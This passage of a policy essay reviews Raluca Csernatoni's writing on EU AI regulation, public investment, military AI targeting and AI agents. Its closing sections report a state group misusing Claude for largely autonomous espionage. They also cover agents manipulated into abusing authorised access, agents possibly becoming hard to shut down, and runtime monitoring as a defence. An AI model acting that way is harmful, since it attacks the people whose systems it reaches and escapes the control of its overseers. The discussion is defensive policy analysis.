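Deregulation wouldn't necessarily help. A reputation for heavy regulation can outlast the rules that created it, and investors also dislike rules that keep changing. Rangone reports the critics' case at length but objects that amending the AI Act months before its main duties apply makes the law less predictable. Stable rules and a clear account of how much the Act leaves unregulated might help founders more than cuts would. To settle the question, researchers would have to find out why founders leave. Csernatoni relies on general observations on this point.

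### The AI liability directive

Csernatoni's main example of deregulation is the withdrawn AI liability directive. The AI Act sets conditions for putting a system on the market, whereas the directive would have helped people claim compensation after a system harmed them, mainly through a presumption of causality.

Suppose a baker in Lyon applies for a loan to move to larger premises. Her bank uses scoring software whose developer skipped a legally required check for errors in the training data. The software gives her a low score, the bank turns her down, and she loses the deposit on her new lease. If she sues the developer under ordinary fault-based law, she has to prove that the developer was careless, that the carelessness lowered her score, and that the low score cost her the deposit. The link between the carelessness and the score is the hardest to prove, because she would need access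 to the model and its training data, and an expert who could show that the software would have scored her higher with clean data.

Under the directive, she would still have had to prove the carelessness and the loss, and to show that the carelessness was reasonably likely to have affected her score. The court would then have presumed that it did, and the developer would have had to disprove this, for instance by correcting the data and running her application again. The developer has the model, so it can run that test far more cheaply than she can.

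Csernatoni writes that scrapping the directive "erases critical legal safeguards". This is too strong, because the directive never became law and the baker keeps whatever rights French law already gives her. People physically injured by a defective product can also claim compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software. But Ruschemeier points out that it does not cover discrimination, violations of personal rights or purely financial damage, such as the baker's lost deposit.

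Opponents of the liability directive feared it would overlap with existing EU and national laws and create legal uncertainty. Ruschemeier answers that without it, the rules for these remaining cases will differ across the 27 member states, and that it is unclear how this reduces red tape. A company that sells the same software across Europe now faces more of the fragmentation that Draghi and Csernatoni both want to end.

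### Public money and EuroStack

Csernatoni calls it a myth that free markets and light regulation created Silicon Valley. The US government funded Cold War research, defence projects and early-stage companies. The internet, GPS and the technologies behind Apple's products all grew out of public investment, and private investors arrived once the state had absorbed the risk. She concludes that lasting innovation depends on long-term public funding.

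The history supports her on the importance of public money, but it can't show that light rules were unimportant, because American technology companies benefited from both. A 1996 US law, for example, shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Public research alone is also not enough. The World Wide Web was invented at CERN, the publicly funded physics laboratory near Geneva, but the companies that grew rich on it were mostly American. Von der Leyen has held up CERN as a model for Europe's AI computing centres.

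Csernatoni recommends that the EU use public investment to draw in private capital, so that promising start-ups do not have to move abroad or sell to foreign buyers. She also wants clearer rules, especially for dual-use AI. Her most ambitious remedy is EuroStack, a proposal to build European capacity at every layer of digital infrastructure, from chips and cloud to AI models. India's public digital systems partly inspired it. In March 2025 nearly a hundred industry leaders, from small digital firms to Airbus and the cloud provider OVHcloud, backed it in an open letter to the Commission. Csernatoni asked in 2024 who benefits from each story about AI, and the question applies to EuroStack too, since European cloud companies stand to gain from public contracts that favour European suppliers.

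Csernatoni reports that in February 2025 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, proposed a sovereign technology fund, starting with €10 billion, to make Europe's digital ecosystem more independent. The foundation estimated that complete independence would cost €300 billion over ten years, with part of the money coming from private investors. Csernatoni does not say which layers of the ecosystem should come first if the money falls short. The order matters because open-source software is cheap compared with a cutting-edge chip factory, and a half-finished project could leave Europe dependent at the layers where a foreign government has the most leverage.

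Sceptics doubt that any such programme can work. *EU digital sovereignty is a grand delusion in a sharper suit* (2026), an opinion piece in Brussels Signal, cites ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines for chip factories, as a company that grew over decades through good engineering, patient capital and supplier networks, without a sovereignty programme. Csernatoni also wants patient capital, but she expects the state to supply much of it.

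Richard Youngs, also writing for Carnegie Europe, questions the EU's focus on sovereignty. Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad (2026), at the Oxford Internet Institute, distinguish present from future sovereignty in *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty* and ask whether Europe will shape the next technological paradigm or simply inherit it. This is a difficulty for EuroStack because money that Europe spends on copying today's American cloud is not available for whatever replaces it.

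### The amended AI Act

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament passed them in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). They entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Those rules will now start 16 months late for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 12 months late for AI inside products. Legislators delayed them partly so that companies would have the necessary technical standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

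The EU also exempted machinery from direct application of the Act, though the Commission can set requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery law instead. In other respects the Act became stricter. From December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, according to the Council of the EU. The AI Office gained a larger role in enforcement. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, notes that they rolled back nothing already in force.

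The EU has postponed far more than it has repealed, a milder outcome than the dismantling Csernatoni feared. But someone whom hiring software wrongly rejects in mid-2027 will lack both the Act's delayed high-risk protections and the easier claim for compensation that the liability directive would have allowed. The amendments also widen the legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). When the Commission proposed this, Rangone warned that it could legitimise large datasets that had broken earlier rules, and so entrench the dominant companies. She also criticised the fast-track procedure, which included no full public consultation or impact assessment. That objection supports Csernatoni's claim that deregulation weakens democratic oversight.

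### From AI factories to gigafactories

The EU has gone further towards the public investment that Csernatoni wanted, at least on paper. Its AI factories give start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers, data and technical support. In December 2024 the EU's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, chose seven consortia to build the first, with €2.1 billion from the EU and member states. There are now 19, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

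The next step is up to seven much larger gigafactories. The EU and 18 member states plan to buy computing time from them, so that private investors can count on a large customer from the start. The Commission hopes that up to €10 billion of public money will attract at least €20 billion of private investment (El Derecho, *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, 2026). This plan is close to Csernatoni's first remedy. But when the call for bids opened in July 2026, only about €1 billion was firmly committed (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, 2026). Most of the public share is to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

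Bids were originally due on 12 November. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that none had arrived and that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December. Bidders on large tenders often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids three weeks before the deadline proves little. The further delays are more significant. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), EuroHPC has extended the deadline for one of the two categories of site to 4 February 2027 so that member states can finish their budget procedures. Bidders for the other category now have until 30 December.

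Csernatoni had expected this kind of trouble. In the interview with Ülgen, she said that the Commission sets common rules for the single market, but money for innovation and industry still comes largely from national budgets. France and Germany support European projects in principle while protecting their own companies. Smaller countries fear that a single plan would favour the large ones. Some eastern and Baltic members put alignment with the United States first because they rely on it for their security. National interests are already influencing the gigafactories. Agence Europe reports that France has promised to order €100 million of computing capacity from the winning project in France.

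The gigafactories will also run largely on foreign hardware. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. European ownership of a data centre protects its users if an American cloud provider withdraws its service, but not if Washington restricts chip exports or uses its control over access to frontier models.

In her May 2025 paper, Csernatoni wondered whether anyone needed computing on such a scale. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had just released a model that it said needed far less computing power and energy than its rivals. Csernatoni took this as a sign that geopolitical competition and corporate interests, rather than necessity, might be driving the huge American investments. She was also concerned about the environment, because data centres already used 2.7 percent of the EU's electricity and their consumption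 was forecast to rise by 28 percent by 2030.

Technology companies have since built more data centres. Greater efficiency need not reduce demand, because people use AI more when each answer costs less, and developers can spend the savings on larger models. The boom does not fully refute Csernatoni, since companies can build too much, and she expected competition to keep favouring ever-larger facilities. But DeepSeek did not remove Europe's need for computing power. The EU has reached the same conclusion and requires some gigafactories to have at least 100,000 advanced processors by the second phase, according to Agence Europe.

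### Technology billionaires

In *Corporate Geopolitics* (October 2025), Csernatoni turned from companies' market power to the people who own them. She argues that a handful of technology billionaires now rival states in influence. Her main example is Starlink, the satellite network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk supplied it to Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in 2022, and it became vital for military communications. Months later he declined to maintain the service for a Ukrainian drone mission. Musk was unelected, and it was unclear whether even the US government could have compelled him to provide it.

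She calls the result a hybrid form of sovereignty. States still make laws, but they often govern through companies, whose internal rules help determine who can speak online or connect to a network. She wants governments to agree in advance with technology companies on what happens to critical services in a crisis, and to write international norms for companies' conduct in war. She also wants governments to diversify their suppliers and "democratize" technology at every layer. The advance agreements are the most concrete of these ideas. A contract could, for example, forbid a satellite company from switching off coverage without notice during a war. Csernatoni does not say who would democratically control an algorithm or a data centre, or how.

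Starlink appears in the May paper too, but there the threat comes from Washington, which had shown it was willing to use the network to put pressure on Ukraine. A contract with SpaceX might restrain Musk, but it would offer little protection if the US government ordered him to break it. A European network would remove both dangers but could create a new one. Csernatoni wants the EU to foster European AI champions, and if they succeed, their owners will also control infrastructure that governments cannot do without. Her case for public accountability applies to those owners as much as to Musk.

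## AI in war, defence technology and cyber agents, 2026

### The fog of AI war

Seven weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Csernatoni's *The Fog of AI War* (2026) compared the use of AI in that war with its use in Ukraine and Gaza. She starts with the benefits, which she thinks any serious European policy has to acknowledge. Armies can send machines instead of soldiers into the most dangerous areas. In Ukraine, AI retrained on classified battlefield data has raised the rate at which drones engage targets. During Iranian barrages, Israeli command systems matched American and Israeli interceptors to incoming missiles so that none were wasted. The American LUCAS attack drone, first used in combat in Iran, identifies objects visually instead of flying to fixed coordinates. Csernatoni considers it more precise and less dangerous to civilians than the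 Iranian Shahed drone it was copied from. She gives no figures for these gains, and the Shahed, which Russia has fired at Ukrainian cities for years, is easy to improve on.

Csernatoni's main argument is that a person still authorises each attack but has no real time to check who the target is, weigh the harm to civilians or decide against striking. Commanders used to know too little, but AI now sends them scores, ranked lists and recommendations faster than anyone can evaluate them. She compares their approval to a signature on a document, which investigators can trace but which has no effect on the content.

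Csernatoni's figures come from reports about the Israeli army in Gaza. The Lavender system used surveillance data to score tens of thousands of Palestinian men. Analysts reportedly spent an average of 20 seconds on each recommendation, largely to confirm that the target was male. At that pace, one analyst can review 180 recommendations an hour. A parallel system, Gospel, recommended 200 infrastructure targets in under two weeks, about 100 times the rate of human officers, who might previously have produced 50 in a year.

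Gospel's output shows how quickly a target list can grow, but not how carefully people checked it, because an army can add reviewers. The Lavender figure is stronger evidence of poor checking, since nobody can judge in 20 seconds whether an attack would harm too many civilians. But the software did not impose that limit. A recommendation can wait until someone has time to review it, so AI makes human review meaningless only if an army allows it. If a proper review took an hour, the same analysts could handle only one target for every 180 they handled before. Commanders who want the higher number will not accept that, so Csernatoni has good reason to want rules about pace.

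Csernatoni had described the same shift in January in *Is Europe Ready for AI-Driven War?*, an episode of Carnegie's podcast Europe Inside Out. She said that AI used to support military decisions but now structures them, so that "humans are being reorganized around machines and machine logic". She saw the danger as people trusting brittle, noisy systems too much, and dismissed superintelligence as science fiction. The analysts who used Lavender fit her description well, because the system generated the names and determined their workload.

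The other guest, Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, said that a commander who chooses to deploy a system is "on the hook for its effects". In April, Csernatoni wrote that AI spreads decisions across developers, officials, operators and commanders "until responsibility disappears". Dorsey is right that the law still holds someone responsible. Csernatoni's worry is more convincing as a point about evidence, because a court would struggle to establish what an officer could have known after looking at a file for 20 seconds.

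On Iran, Csernatoni could cite only reports that American forces used large language models to process satellite images, assess intercepted signals and run battle simulations. According to later press reports citing US officials, outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame for a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The cause is disputed, so Minab doesn't yet prove Csernatoni's thesis. Outdated intelligence can lead to deadly mistakes even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed old maps. Speed may still have contributed at Minab by leaving people less time to notice the mistake.

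Csernatoni proposes that armies treat the "deliberative pause", the time a person needs to evaluate and override a recommendation, as a strategic asset. She also wants Europe to set enforceable red lines for every stage from research and procurement to export controls and military doctrine. She does not say what the red lines would be or who would enforce them on armies that member states command. Dorsey suggests that Europeans, as clients of American defence companies, could start by refusing to buy a system until the seller demonstrates that it complies with Europe's legal obligations.

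Csernatoni accepts that missile defence needs machine speed, so the pause can apply only to some decisions. An incoming missile leaves minutes at most, and shooting it down rarely requires a judgement about who is a civilian. A building stays put, so a planned strike on one can wait for a new satellite image. The hard cases are targets that move, such as a rocket launcher about to fire. Commanders would have to do most of the thinking beforehand, by deciding which targets to allow, where, and how much doubt rules out an attack.

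Some legitimate targets would escape during a pause, and Csernatoni doesn't estimate how many. The pause also helps only if the reviewer has information that the machine lacked. An officer who studies the same outdated file for an hour will probably make the same mistake.

### Defence technology without a stated purpose

Drones, AI and software are also changing what European governments buy. The European Commission calls this shift "new defense" and promotes it with a roadmap that favours start-ups, low costs, quick innovation cycles and lessons from Ukraine. In *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech*, published in June, Csernatoni (2026) objects that the EU is funding the shift without saying which conflicts it is preparing for, what military effects it wants or which political limits it will keep.

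The EU's flagship projects deal with drones, the eastern border, missiles and vulnerable satellites. Csernatoni considers them necessary, but writes that "a shield is a posture, not a strategy". The projects show how Europe might withstand pressure but give little indication of how it would hold the initiative in a war. She made a similar complaint about the EU's military AI projects in 2023, when much less money was at stake. On the podcast she added that Ukraine experiments so quickly because its existence is at risk, whereas the EU is not at war and could make wartime habits permanent without matching safeguards.

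Csernatoni thinks Europe lacks "strategic conversion", the capacity to turn civilian inventions into military equipment and to bring the results of defence research back into the civilian economy. For example, an army facing electronic jamming might want software that keeps farm drones on course when the satellite signal fails. The army could pay to make the software sturdier, and mountain rescuers could later use the improved version. Csernatoni insists on limits so that Europe does not turn every start-up, laboratory and data collection into a defence asset. In the drone example, a limit might keep the farmers' aerial pictures out of military training data unless the farmers agree. She proposes no such rule herself, though it would determine whether conversion avoids the militarised view of innovation that she criticised in 2023.

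Her other concern is Europe's dependence on foreign technology. She writes that, by some estimates, the EU imports around 80 percent of its digital infrastructure and most of the foundation models it uses. She does not name the estimates. Even if the figure is right, it is a poor measure of military risk, because it puts a ministry's payroll software in the same category as the satellite link that guides its drones.

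Csernatoni rejects self-sufficiency as neither affordable nor desirable. She wants Europe to have enough leverage to keep operating when a supplier changes its terms. The security strategy should therefore identify where armies need computing under European control, which sensitive functions need European AI models, and where relying on a trusted partner is enough. That would also give EuroStack the order of priorities that her 2025 paper left out.

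Csernatoni wrote all this as advice for a new European security strategy, which does not appear to have been published by late November 2026. In January, a Commission spokesman promised the strategy within six months, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission gives itself six months to present a new global security* (2026). In July, Tóthová's briefing for the European Parliament, *New European security strategy* (2026), gave the third quarter as the expected date. Meanwhile, von der Leyen has backed another new body, a European Security Council with Britain, Norway, Ukraine and Canada, according to The Straits Times' *EU's von der Leyen backs European Security Council and 'playbook' against sabotage* (2026).

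The plans suggest that the strategy will only partly address her concerns. Tóthová expects it to support strategic autonomy and to discuss defence innovation and the vulnerabilities that new technologies bring. It would also cover energy, supply chains, migration, organised crime and relations with Washington. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, notes that its drafters want to keep it short. A short text on so many subjects has little room to specify which computers an army must control. Pauline Veron, in *A new European security strategy*, warns that without political support it could become one more document among many.

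That support is uncertain. Csernatoni notes that several governments are wary of defence projects led by the Commission and want to leave such choices to member states and NATO. Höller (2026) reports in *EU abruptly shelves Kallas-led defense panel after pushback from Berlin, Paris, Rome* that the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, cancelled a new advisory group on defence in September, hours before its launch, after Germany, France and Italy objected. Since these governments objected even to an advisory group, they are unlikely to let EU institutions define the wars they should prepare for.

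Many people in European defence worry more about the pace of rearmament than about its direction. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Kallas called for shorter procurement times and criticised governments that protect their own industries, The Journal reported. According to a leaked EU document, readiness plans are at risk despite record spending (Euronews, *Europe’s rearmament faces a reality check, leaked EU document reveals*, 2026). Three weeks later, the EU's military chief also complained about the pace (Euronews, *Europe is stepping up, but not fast enough, EU military chief warns*, 2026).

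Their argument is better for ammunition and air defence, because everyone knows what these are for and no army should delay an order because a strategy is late. Csernatoni's case is stronger for AI that recommends targets. If an army buys the software before it has a strategy, the supplier may already have decided how much operators can see and how easily they can refuse its recommendations. A clear purpose could also speed up joint purchases, because 27 governments have to agree on what they need before they can order it together. It would do less to reduce the protection of national industries, which Kallas complained about.

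### AI agents and runtime oversight

Two weeks after the June commentary, Csernatoni and Patryk Pawlak, a visiting scholar at Carnegie Europe, published *When AI Agents Attack* (2026), about AI systems that plan, use tools and act over many steps with little human direction. They argue that EU rules rely too heavily on checking a product before it goes on the market. This works for conventional software, which behaves in much the same way each time. An agent's behaviour depends on its task, the data it processes and the tools it can use, and it may carry instructions over from one session to the next, so an agent that passes an assessment today may behave less safely next month. An outsider can also manipulate an agent into misusing access that its owner gave it. Security tools that look for intruders may miss this because the agent is authorised to use the system.

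Their most important case is an espionage campaign that the American AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had misused its model Claude, and that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation without human guidance. Claude's safety training failed to prevent this. These are the company's own findings, but Google and OpenAI also reported that state-linked groups were misusing their models.

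Two other examples support the argument less well. Microsoft's Copilot assistant summarised confidential emails for weeks because of a coding error, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed private data through a badly configured database. Both were ordinary software faults that thorough testing before release might have caught. Moltbook better illustrates scale. About 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million agents, nearly 90 each, which makes it hard to trace an action to a person.

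Csernatoni and Pawlak want to add runtime oversight, which means monitoring and limiting a system after deployment. For example, a hospital that uses an agent to order supplies would give it a separate digital identity, so that its actions aren't mistaken for a nurse's. The agent could read stock lists but not patient records, and a person would have to approve large payments. A log would record each step, a monitor would raise the alarm if the agent tried something unusual, and staff could suspend it at once. The hospital would report serious failures so that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and national response teams could tell an isolated fault from a wider attack.

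None of this restrains attackers, who will not supervise their own agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak therefore also want oversight of the services that attackers rent, including AI models, cloud computing, hosting and payments. Providers could look for suspicious use and cut off hostile customers if the law gave them clear authority.

The AI Act requires more runtime oversight than these critics suggest. Companies that sell high-risk systems must keep monitoring them after sale, and organisations that use them must supervise them and keep logs. But these duties depend on a list of uses, which may not cover an office assistant that can read everyone's email. Military systems are exempt, and the duties will not apply before December 2027.

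Speed is a harder problem, because a hospital clerk who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions a day will soon review them as hastily as the analysts who gave each of Lavender's targets 20 seconds. Csernatoni and Pawlak accept that enforcement may have to be partly automated, and they say that how to govern defensive agents that fight hostile ones is largely unexplored. People could still decide on the few most important actions, provided someone has identified them in advance.

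The paper also treats loss of control as a practical risk. According to the paper, misaligned goals, manipulation or failures that spread among agents could turn tools into "semi-independent threat actors" that are hard to trace, redirect or shut down. In 2024 Csernatoni had discussed fears of uncontrollable AI mainly as a narrative, and as recently as January she had set superintelligence aside. The new argument does not depend on superintelligence, only on an agent with broad access, enough skill to keep operating and no reliable off switch. The paper documents no agent that escaped its operators in this way. Four months later, however, the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) listed "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the shocks that the EU had recently witnessed.

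Csernatoni and Pawlak recommend "asymmetric resilience" for Europe's own defence. The EU would invest in AI that detects and contains attacks, in backup systems and in fast recovery, so that attackers gain less from each success. It would not try to match American or Chinese offensive power in cyberspace. Hospitals, small towns and local utilities would need particular help because they have the fewest specialists.

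A test by the UK's AI Security Institute gives this strategy some support. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April 2026, was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, but it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. That result covers one early model, and later ones may do better. Resilience also does little to punish attackers, who can try again. Csernatoni and Pawlak concede this when they write that a European push for international limits on autonomous cyber weapons would need credible deterrence behind it.

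### Dependence on American models

Defenders who use AI need reliable access to good models, and Europe gets most of its frontier models from the United States. In February 2026 the US secretary of defence demanded that Anthropic allow unrestricted military use of Claude and threatened to end its $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI had a military contract.

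In April, Csernatoni took this as a sign that Washington sees limits on military AI as obstacles to innovation. In July, Csernatoni and Pawlak argued that if the US government can press a company to relax its safeguards, European users cannot treat those safeguards as permanent and need controls of their own. Anthropic kept its two limits, so the case is better evidence of government pressure than of a company giving way. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect more pressure as Washington builds AI into a more offensive cyber strategy while Europe still favours legal restraint.

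In the second case, a US export-control order made Anthropic suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In practice this disabled the models for every customer. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that a single government can abruptly change who may use the most capable models.

Even a brief suspension could leave a European company without the models it relies on to detect intrusions. American customers lost access too, so part of the danger is relying on any single supplier. The Commission's draft Cloud and AI Development Act, presented in June, would support European work on frontier AI for cybersecurity, but Csernatoni and Pawlak expect it to take years to adopt and implement. Until then, a power company could keep a weaker model on its own computers as a backup that no foreign government could switch off remotely.
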